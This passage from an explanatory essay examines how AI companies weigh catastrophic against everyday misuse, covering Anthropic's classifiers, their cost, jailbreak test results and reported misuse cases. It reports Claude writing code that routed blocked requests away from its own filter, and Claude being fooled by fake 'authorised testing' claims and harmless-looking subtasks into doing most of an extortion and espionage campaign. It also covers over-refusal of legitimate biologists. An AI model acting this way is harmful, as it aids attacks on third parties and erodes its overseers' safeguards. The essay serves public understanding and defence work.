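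2. A language model without the usual training to refuse writes questions covering the whole list, along with answers to them. Each example comes from a known item on the list, so developers already know whether the filter should block it.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and disguises them with known jailbreak techniques. A language model also invents new attacks.
4. Developers train a classifier on all these examples, adding a large pool of harmless material so that it doesn't block too much.
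5. When someone uses Claude, one classifier checks the request. Another scores the answer as Claude writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score gets too high, the answer stops.

Developers can cover a new danger by changing the list and repeating the other steps. They could therefore use the method against everyday abuse too, but only where someone can write rules that separate forbidden requests from permitted ones. Such rules would be hard to write for scams like the grandchild message.

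*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic paper, describes a redesign of the screening. Testers had found ways to make a request and its answer look harmless when read separately, so the new "exchange classifier" reads them together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation than the previous filters.

The researchers then split the screening into two stages, a first check that uses little compute and a better classifier, much as OpenAI had done for ChatGPT agent. The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because suspicious conversations go to the better classifier instead of being refused immediately.

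Suppose running the better classifier on every conversation takes 1 unit of compute. In the first two-stage design, the first classifier used about a third as much compute and passed about 10% of conversations to the better one, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passes on about 5.5% of conversations, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

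### What the filters cost

Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of requests refused on Anthropic's consumer service by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the January 2026 version needs about 1% more computing and has a refusal rate of 0.05%. Anthropic made all of these measurements itself.

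Anthropic describes the change in refusals as an 87% drop. But in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four systems, most of that drop came before the new design. The table's middle column is based on the assumption that the previous generation added the same 23.7% to compute as the first research version.

| System | Implied extra computing | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 23.7% | 0.073% |
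| Exchange classifier | 35.6% | 0.038% |
| First two-stage design | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| January 2026 version | 0.8% | 0.050% |

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that Fortune (2026) dates to 26 January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. This seems to conflict with the 1% figure.

The figures can all be right, because the percentage depends on what the model costs to run as well as what the filter costs. The 23.7% applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Opus 4 sold for five times the price, and if it also cost five times as much to run, the same filter would have added 4.7%. Anthropic's 1% is for Opus 4, so the new filter would add about 5% on a model that cost a fifth as much to run.

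Another possible explanation is that Amodei was describing the older filters, which were still doing the blocking. In December 2025 the new version was still in what Cunningham and colleagues call a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Amodei didn't name the models, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### What the testing covered

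For the first paper, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype of the filters and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But this prototype refused far more harmless requests than later versions. The 23.7% and 0.38-point figures come from a second version, which Sharma and colleagues tested automatically. It stopped more than 95% of attacks, while the model without filters refused 14%. The strongest evidence that the filters worked therefore came from a different system than the evidence that they were practical to use.

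Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the January 2026 version and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. Paid testing can still miss weaknesses. No participant in Anthropic's reward programme had found a universal jailbreak for the first two-stage design, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The temptation to drop a filter

Amodei worries that companies will stop paying for these filters. In an essay passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that some other companies have added classifiers, but nothing requires a company to keep them, and over time there may be "a prisoner's dilemma" in which companies cut costs by removing theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

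The following example uses invented numbers. Two companies are each worth $400 billion and each spend $10 billion a year on running their models. A filter adds 5%, or $0.5 billion, to that bill. Without a filter, a company's model adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a biological disaster that would ruin the whole industry, including both companies. Each missing filter therefore costs each company an average of $0.4 billion a year.

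| Yearly cost to a company | Rival keeps its filter | Rival drops its filter |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its filter | $0.5bn | $0.9bn |
| Company drops its filter | $0.4bn | $0.8bn |

A company saves $0.1 billion by dropping its filter, whatever its rival does. If both drop their filters for this reason, each loses $0.8 billion a year, compared with $0.5 billion if both had kept them.

The dilemma exists only while the filter costs more than the $0.4 billion it saves its owner and less than the $0.8 billion it saves the two companies together. That is between 4% and 8% of a $10 billion bill. As the filter's cost falls, the companies can enter this range and then leave it.

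| Filter's share of the bill | Yearly cost | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | $2.37bn | Both drop their filters, and save money by doing so |
| 5% | $0.5bn | Both drop their filters, though both would gain if neither did |
| 1% | $0.1bn | Both keep their filters |

At a cost of 23.7%, the companies' interests conflict with society's. If the disaster did $5 trillion of damage, each filter would save society $5 billion a year, far more than it cost. At a cost of 1%, a company gains by keeping its filter even if its rival drops its own. Research that makes filters cheaper can therefore partly substitute for a law requiring them.

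Computing is only part of the cost, though. Suppose that when just one company has a filter, its refusals drive customers worth $0.4 billion in annual profit to the rival. The dilemma then returns even at 1%. If the rival keeps its filter, a company has a net cost of $0.1 billion with a filter and zero without one, because profit from the new customers offsets the added risk. Now that computing is cheap, wrongful refusals may be the bigger threat to the filters.

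The result also depends on how likely a disaster is. If going without a filter raised the yearly chance of a disaster by only 1 in 100,000, even the 1% filter would cost the companies more than it saved them.

Mowshowitz is less troubled than Amodei by the filters' weaknesses. He argues that someone can get around any filter, but most people who want to do harm won't make the effort, so a filter works if it is "sufficiently hard and annoying" to beat. He doesn't think this is the best long-term solution, and expects it will soon make sense to require such defences by law.

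### Five cases from September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report offers some evidence of what the filters do in practice. The company did not claim that any of the scientists it described meant harm. It withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

In May 2026 the biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, to affect how well it spreads and evades the immune system. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

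The filter blocked every exchange connected with the application. Anthropic investigated anyway and traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies.

The platform's operator returned within days. It began sending biology requests to other companies' more permissive models and added a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the operator presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the write-up of its results, which now emphasised that the altered virus had lost functions rather than gained them.

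This case suggests changing the two-company example so that everyone one company refuses goes to the other. A filter at only one company then prevents nothing. With a 1% filter at both companies, each pays $0.1 billion a year. If one drops its filter, both face the full $0.8 billion risk, and the other gains nothing by spending $0.1 billion on its own. Each company therefore wants to keep its filter only if it expects the other to do the same. Cheap filters alone would no longer be enough, because each company would also need some assurance that its rival will keep its filter.

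The filters had mixed results in the other four cases:

- A researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models kept the researcher to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical.
- A customer of a reseller had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
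- Two researchers studied venoms and toxins, largely in search of medicines. The filter mostly let this work through, although it could also have produced harmful compounds. One of the researchers told Claude to keep the substances vague in progress reports.

Anthropic says the filter worked as designed in the toxin cases, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons. The people in these cases were working scientists, some of them in state research programmes, and a filter can't determine an expert's intent from a technical question. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Vetting would add evidence of who is asking, which a filter alone doesn't have.

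The cases don't show that anyone was close to making a weapon, or that Claude had brought anyone much closer. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### A trial with novices

The filter is meant to stop novices, and there is some direct evidence on how much AI helps them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched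 off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble getting accurate answers from them.

The models in the trial included Opus 4, which had prompted Anthropic's precaution. By contrast, Anthropic had reported that its models outperformed specialists on some written biology tests. If the trial is a better guide than the tests, the filters probably prevented little in their first months.

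But the trial was too small to settle whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and so few did that even a doubling of the odds of success would probably have gone undetected. There were also signs that AI helped. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

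Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Someone planning mass murder might be more skilled or persistent than a typical volunteer, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those of mid-2025. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the need for filters on Opus 4 than against the need for them on today's models.

### Researchers refused, and a reputation served

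The filters hinder biologists. The refusal rate of 0.05% is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If one request in a thousand concerned advanced biology, and all the refusals fell on those requests, the filters would refuse half of them.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, in 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent those users to a weaker model. It knew this would frustrate legitimate researchers, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut these blocks by about 85% in August, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also charges users for requests that the biology filter blocks before Claude has answered, which it says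 is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

The filters may also help Anthropic's business, because the company presents itself as unusually careful. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the founder of a service that helps remove models' guardrails, who said Anthropic was "making a big bet on their brand". He has a commercial reason to dislike refusals, but he could be right. If customers and recruits choose Anthropic because they think it takes catastrophic risks seriously, the filters fit the incentive version of the critics' claim. They would still count against the spending version, because the money goes to preventing catastrophic misuse whatever the motive.

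Reputation is a poor explanation for what Anthropic chose to filter. Anthropic built its ASL-3 measures to stop a novice from getting help through a long series of laboratory steps. Giving that help would be much more dangerous than giving one alarming answer, such as the formula for sarin, but much harder for a journalist to demonstrate. A screenshot of the one answer can embarrass a chatbot's maker. The measures often block such answers too, but the company said that this was not their aim.

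## What tests and published research show about priorities

In 2025, testers at the UK AI Security Institute found that biological weapons were the hardest subject to get AI models to help with. That is what we would expect if other companies put as much weight on biological weapons as Anthropic does. The results are among the best public evidence of which harms companies guard against most, although they measure how strong the safeguards are, not what they cost.

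### Ten minutes or five hours

The institute judges a safeguard by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Xander Davies calls this a "pretty rough metric". The differences are large enough for a rough measure to show them.

| What the testers compared | Shorter time | Longer time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests to one model | About 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) | Davies |
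| Biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | More than 7 hours (newer model) | UK AI Security Institute |
| Recent models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | Davies |

On the older of the two leading models, the tester only had to find and use a publicly known weakness. On the newer model, the testers had to invent a jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer. Once their safeguards were bypassed, the models it tested gave answers about as accurate as those of similar models with no safeguards.

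The UK AI Security Institute used data from a public red-teaming competition to test whether more capable models are harder to trick. It compared each model's score on a set of hard science questions with how well the model resisted attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that resistance depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into its defences.

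The low R² makes one rival explanation unlikely but doesn't prove this one. But the institute has seen some of the work firsthand, because it has helped OpenAI and Anthropic find and repair weaknesses. Davies also attributes the gap between biology and other requests to "dedicated investment" by companies.

He adds that this gap explains why people on Twitter often post examples of a new model's toxic output soon after its release, even though the company's safety report made it look very robust. A company that cared most about avoiding embarrassment would have done more to prevent those posts.

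Neither Davies nor the institute lists the "other" harmful requests, which could include chemical weapons or hacking as well as scams and harassment. The comparison therefore shows that companies guard against harmful biology requests better than against other harmful requests, but not that they guard against catastrophic misuse better than against everyday abuse.

The figures also suggest that the work on biology did little to protect anything else. A leading model's biology defences could once be broken in ten minutes. A model whose biology defences held for about five hours could still be broken on other requests in ten minutes. The institute did not name the models, so this is not a clean before-and-after test. It also does not directly test the inoculation argument, which needs defences to transfer in the opposite direction, from everyday abuse to weapons.

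### Four companies under the same attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies. The researchers work with FAR.AI, the non-profit that had tested ChatGPT agent a year earlier. They combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 based on an experienced red-teamer's judgement. They called an attack a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

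| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok and nearly half of those on Gemini were universal jailbreaks. The costs apply to an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own software, and the group warns that they aren't market prices.

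Claude and GPT may be vulnerable despite the zeros. When 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that their techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 working attacks could remain undiscovered. They did not test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which work better against strong defences but cost more. A cost of $14,000, which is only a lower limit, would not stop a well-funded group.

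A person may also need much less than a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in an area, but the federal investigators who got ChatGPT and Claude to help plan a bombing and an attack on the power grid needed answers about only those two plots.

Claude's result in biology may also have come with many refusals of legitimate questions, because FAR.AI tested Fable 5 before Anthropic relaxed its near-total block on biology queries. FAR.AI ranked the models by how well they resisted attacks, and a model can do better on that measure by refusing legitimate biologists too. The block can't explain the whole result, because Claude also resisted attacks in the other four areas.

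FAR.AI tested only weapons and hacking, so the leaderboard can show which companies defend best in those areas, but not whether any of them neglects scams or sexual deepfakes. Timm and colleagues write that developers have put the most effort into defences against biological weapons and hacking. They infer that a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too, which is reasonable, but they did not test it.

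### Grok's narrow improvement

Timm and colleagues also tested the previous version of Grok, 4.3. Their expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Hacking was the cheapest area to break, at $24.

Many of the expert-guided jailbreaks worked in three or more areas at once. If xAI had learned to recognise the techniques themselves, its results should have improved in every area. The pattern looks more like a better filter for biological content, which wouldn't stop the same techniques from working for chemical weapons or explosives. This counts against the inoculation argument, because if a defence against biological weapons doesn't protect against chemical ones, a defence against scams seems unlikely to protect against either.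 But Grok shows only what one company did, and a company that tried to block the techniques might do better.

The grading made biology look somewhat safer than it was. Timm and colleagues used AI models to grade the answers, then checked a sample by hand and found that the models had missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology, compared with 11% in hacking. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, too low to count as a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI used the same method for both versions of Grok, so the fall from ten to zero is probably a real improvement. Comparisons between biology and the other areas are less reliable.

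The results for Grok and Gemini support the shortfall version of the critics' claim. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, argues that other developers already use known defences against every weakness it found. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment, which Google could easily have afforded. The cap on Google's losses does little to excuse the shortfall, because the company is worth far more than the $200 billion at which the catastrophe safeguard in the earlier worked example began to pay for itself.

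Google may have caught up since then. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that holds public red-teaming competitions, gives results for models released in November 2026. Individual attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For chemical weapons, the rates were 5.7% and 1.4%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success in biology after 11 tries on Google's model and 24 on OpenAI's.

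This gap is much smaller than FAR.AI's, but one successful attempt is much less useful than a universal jailbreak. Neither model did better on biology than on chemistry, so the strength in biology that the UK testers found may not appear in every test.

### Why a strong defence may not be an expensive one

These times and prices don't show how much companies spend on each subject. Companies may well spend more on biology, where safeguards take thirty times as long to break as in other subjects, but there are two reasons why a company could get this result without spending more.

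Fewer innocent requests resemble requests for help with biological weapons than resemble requests for help with scams. In an example with invented numbers, one request in 1,000 resembles a biological weapons request, while one in 20 resembles a scam request. The second group includes fundraising letters, payment reminders and messages to grandparents. The company buys two equally good filters, one for each risk, at the same price, and allows each to wrongly refuse one in 2,000 of all requests.

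| | Biology filter | Scam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent requests that resemble misuse | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Wrongful refusals the company will accept | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Share of lookalikes the filter may refuse | 50% | 1% |

The biology filter can refuse half of everything that looks suspicious, but the scam filter has to let through 99% of the innocent messages that resemble scams, so it will also let through many real scams. A red-teamer would find the scam filter much easier to beat, even though the company spent the same on both.

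The other reason is that companies fight much everyday abuse with account monitoring and bans, which a jailbreak test doesn't measure. Scammers usually need many conversations, as the dating-app studio did, so investigators have plenty to notice. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs far fewer, and banning them afterwards doesn't take the instructions back. It would therefore make sense for a company to block weapons requests before answering them and to spend more of its anti-scam budget on investigators. If the UK institute broke such a company's scam refusals in ten minutes, the result wouldn't show how well the company's investigators catch scammers.

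A safeguard's cost is also a poor guide to its strength. Anthropic's redesigned biology filter was both cheaper and harder to bypass, so some of the most effective safeguards may be among the cheapest to run once a company has paid for the research.

Still, the UK testers' results are evidence against the claim that companies spend most on visible abuse. If they did, red-teamers should need longest to break the defences against it, but the testers found almost the reverse. Anyone defending the claim would have to argue that companies spend heavily on bans and investigations that outsiders can't see.

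### The harms that outsiders measure

Outside testers also influence which harms companies guard against, because a published score gives managers a number to improve. On 1 December 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Artificial Analysis' industry partners, including Nvidia and Microsoft, identified these harms as the most concerning.

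The index covers weapons, hacking, self-harm and child safety, and leaves non-consensual sexual imagery and deception for later versions. Artificial Analysis says it excluded areas where the right response is a matter of judgement. That is a fair reason to postpone deception, since a novelist may want help writing a convincing liar, but a weaker one for non-consensual sexual imagery, which few people would defend and which the index still omitted eleven months after the Grok scandal.

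If Holmström and Milgrom are right about measured tasks, an index that covers weapons but not sexual deepfakes could push companies further toward preventing catastrophic misuse, regardless of what angers the public. The index will also reward work on self-harm and child safety, so it won't favor only the prevention of catastrophic misuse.

An earlier FAR.AI test suggests that companies do respond when somebody measures a neglected harm. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, the group's account of its 2025 work, describes a test of whether models would try to persuade simulated users on subjects such as radicalisation and incitement. Many leading models tried when asked, without a jailbreak. FAR.AI gave the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Newer versions of their models tried far less often, and in some cases the rate fell by more than 50 percentage points.

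The companies may have been planning those improvements anyway, and FAR.AI has an interest in showing that its tests have an effect. But if the test did prompt the change, that suggests a private report can sometimes get companies to act without a scandal or bad press, and that the companies had overlooked a harm they could reduce fairly easily.

### What companies publish research about

Published research may also indicate priorities. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 generative AI papers, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With the help of a language model, it classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

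They also searched all titles and abstracts for words related to what they call high-stakes deployment areas, such as medicine, finance, persuasion, misinformation and copyright. To avoid giving a company full credit for shared work, they divided each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, for example, it counted as half an OpenAI paper.

By this count, the companies produced 1,527 papers, of which 67, or 4%, addressed at least one of the high-stakes areas. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks that appear once people are using a product. They blame commercial incentives and an ideology that puts unlikely but catastrophic futures ahead of present problems.

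This is nearly the opposite of the claim that companies concentrate on visible everyday abuse. Most of the high-stakes areas concern harm that people could encounter in an ordinary week, such as bad medical information or a phishing email, and none concerns biological weapons. If the study shows neglect, it is mostly of everyday harm, much of which comes from the product's mistakes rather than misuse.

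Universities have no chatbot to sell, but their figure was only slightly higher, at 6%. Commercial incentives can therefore explain at most a small part of the companies' low figure. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have data on how people use AI products. That may explain why academics write little about deployment, but it makes the companies' low figure more striking.

The individual topics are more revealing than the total. Dividing the paper counts in the study by each group's total output gives these shares:

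| Topic | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Misinformation, phishing and spam | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addictive features | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, and about misinformation and phishing only a third as often. An inaccurate chatbot annoys the customer who pays for it, while a phishing email usually hurts someone else. The pattern fits the economic argument that companies do less about harm to outsiders, but it is weak evidence because the companies' share for misinformation and phishing comes from only eight papers.

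The study has other limits as a guide to priorities. Strauss and colleagues list "phishing" and "spam" among their search terms for misinformation, but not "scam", "fraud" or "deepfake", so they could have missed research on some of the most common kinds of everyday abuse. They excluded the safety reports that companies publish with new models, such as the one in which OpenAI described its protections for Sora. They found only four papers on moderation and filtering, but companies have good reason to keep such methods secret from the people they are trying to stop. The sample also ends two months before Anthropic switched on its biology filters.

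Most importantly, the study did not also count papers on catastrophic misuse. A company could have published very little on weapons too, and put most of its research into making models more capable. Safety and reliability papers made up 16% of the companies' output and 12% of the universities'.

### The opposite criticism

Some critics think companies pay too much attention to catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, says that since its first safety policy Anthropic has focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. She also thinks safety was partly a marketing "veneer" that the company began to drop when it no longer served its interests.

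The test results offer some support for her description of where the effort goes, at least at the companies with the strongest defences. Whether that effort is excessive depends on how one weighs a rare disaster against frequent small harms.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) approaches that problem through the history of nuclear power. Writers on technological risk distinguish individual risk, the chance that a given person will die in a given year, from societal risk, the chance of an event that kills many people at once. The paper draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the field. He proposed limiting the individual risk from nuclear power to about one in 10,000 a year.

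Measuring individual risk and measuring societal risk can lead to very different conclusions about AI. The hypothetical attack from the start of this discussion would kill a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year. In a country of 300 million people, it adds about one in three million to each person's yearly risk of death. That is about 300 times lower than Starr's limit, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk might ignore it. A regulator concerned with societal risk might find the same attack intolerable.

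According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr thought democracies use a mix of both measures, while military organisations and autocracies put too much weight on societal risk. He also thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide what is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over that decision. Their main concern is military AI, where they think talk of existential risk and an arms race with China has led to weaker safety standards.

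There is a good case that companies shouldn't decide alone how much weight to give each kind of harm, but that doesn't mean they chose badly. An elected government could look at the same figures and demand even stronger protection against biological weapons, as well as more work on scams.

Others doubt the companies' motives. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Tobacco companies sowed doubt about an existing danger, whereas AI companies, in Kayser-Bril's account, flood public debate with dangers that might exist later.

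The distraction theory explains what companies say better than what they build. A company that wanted only a distraction could give speeches about biological weapons without paying for a filter that takes experts hours to break. A commentary in Time suggests that genuine concern and fear of legal liability probably both played a part. The theory is more plausible for a company whose safeguards can be broken for $58, though incompetence or haste would explain such weak safeguards equally well.

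Khlaaf and the critics who say that companies neglect catastrophic risks disagree about where companies put their effort, but both could be right that companies do too little. xAI, for example, had weak protection against sexual deepfakes in January 2026 and against most kinds of weapons help in July, so it can't excuse either failure by pointing to its work on the other.

### The missing budgets

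No leading AI company appears to publish its staff numbers or spending by type of misuse, and the available figures are incomplete. The reported size of xAI's AI safety team isn't broken down between work on everyday abuse and work on catastrophic misuse. Amodei has estimated what Anthropic's classifiers cost, but there is no comparable estimate for safeguards against scams or deepfakes.

Even a full set of budgets wouldn't settle the shortfall version of the claim, which depends on what additional spending would achieve. It would be more useful to know what further spending each company considered and why it decided against it. A company could disclose that, along with the staff and computing it devotes to each type of misuse, without helping anyone defeat its safeguards.

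## Hacking, where everyday and catastrophic misuse meet

Outsiders can't see what companies spend on preventing each kind of misuse, but they can check whether defences against everyday abuse also help against catastrophic misuse. Hacking is the best place to look. A thief who wants a hospital's patient records has to find a weak point in its network, get in, collect passwords and move from one machine to the next. Someone who wants to black out a region has to take much the same steps against an electricity company, and only the last ones differ. If defences against small hacks don't help against large ones, defences against scams are unlikely to help against biological weapons.

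Most of the evidence comes from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues report that hackers now use AI in real attacks, relying on the companies' own security analyses. The most detailed accounts are Anthropic's, and they cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught.

### Two campaigns with the same cover story

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, to steal organisations' data and extort them. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including health and emergency services. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak points, helped during the break-ins and sorted the stolen records. It also wrote ransom notes demanding $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. The criminal had given it an instruction file claiming that the work was authorised security testing.

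Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical clues with partners. It also began building a classifier for this type of activity, along with another detection method. Their usefulness against an attack on a power grid depends on which signs they detect. A filter for mass password theft might catch both extortionists and saboteurs, but one for ransom notes would miss saboteurs, who have no reason to send them. Anthropic did not say which signs it used.

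Anthropic had identified that campaign in June 2025. In mid-September it detected a more serious one, which it attributes to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports about 30 targets, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of successful break-ins. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes checking the results and approving the next step.

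The spies told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. The criminal had told essentially the same lie in the summer, and it still worked about three months after Anthropic had seen it. The spies also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

But the spies' sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect them, and the company spent ten days mapping the campaign and banning accounts. It did not say whether the tools it had begun building after the extortion case helped detect them. If those tools did, this would be the clearest example so far of a defence against ordinary crime working against a state.

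After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved its hacking classifiers and began testing prototypes of a system to detect autonomous attacks early. That system should help against a much larger attack if the attacker works the same way. At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, far more than a person could type. But a patient attacker with a single target could work at human speed, and a detector that relied mainly on unusual speed would miss the attack.

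Claude's errors also hindered the spies. It overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check everything. Such errors will hinder attackers less as models become more reliable.

### Spies, students and an activist

The hacking cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report run from December 2025 to August 2026. They show how far the methods of the espionage campaign had spread. Four of the cases bear on larger attacks:

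| Who used Claude | Scale | Bearing on a larger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | More than 20 organisations targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | AI agents rewrote the group's malware whenever security products detected it |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | One automated search produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month |
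| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang | Data taken from about 200 customers of one software company | At an energy company, they claimed to be able to control the current in customers' home car chargers |
| One French-speaking activist | At least 14 of 42 targets breached | The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys |

The car chargers show how close theft can be to sabotage. The gang wanted money, but someone who could switch enough chargers on and off at once might be able to strain a power grid.

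According to Anthropic, none of the attacks depended on a technique new to defenders, and the skill shown in an attack no longer reveals whether a state or a lone criminal is behind it. This supports the inoculation argument, because a defence that stops criminals' methods should also stop many of a state's. It also makes investigators' work harder, because they can no longer dismiss crude attacks as petty crime and focus on sophisticated ones.

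Anthropic banned the accounts it found and says it strengthened its safeguards after each case, but it gives few details. It gave more detail about its analysis of 832 accounts banned for hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they coordinated AI agents rather than for their technical skill. It updated Claude's classifiers to detect these users and expanded its probes, first checks that use little compute and that it also developed for biology, to look for their behaviour. This is close to what the inoculation argument predicts, since Anthropic used a large collection of cases to improve its defences against the most dangerous users. It has not published how many more attackers the changes caught.

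All these defences are weak against stolen keys like the ones the activist used. A key works like a password that lets a program use Claude at the key owner's expense. An attacker with a stolen key therefore uses Claude for free and looks like a legitimate customer. If Anthropic bans the account, it punishes the victim, and the attacker moves to another key. A saboteur could use stolen keys in the same way.

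### Holding back Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at hacking. In tests, it had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan to give the model instead to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

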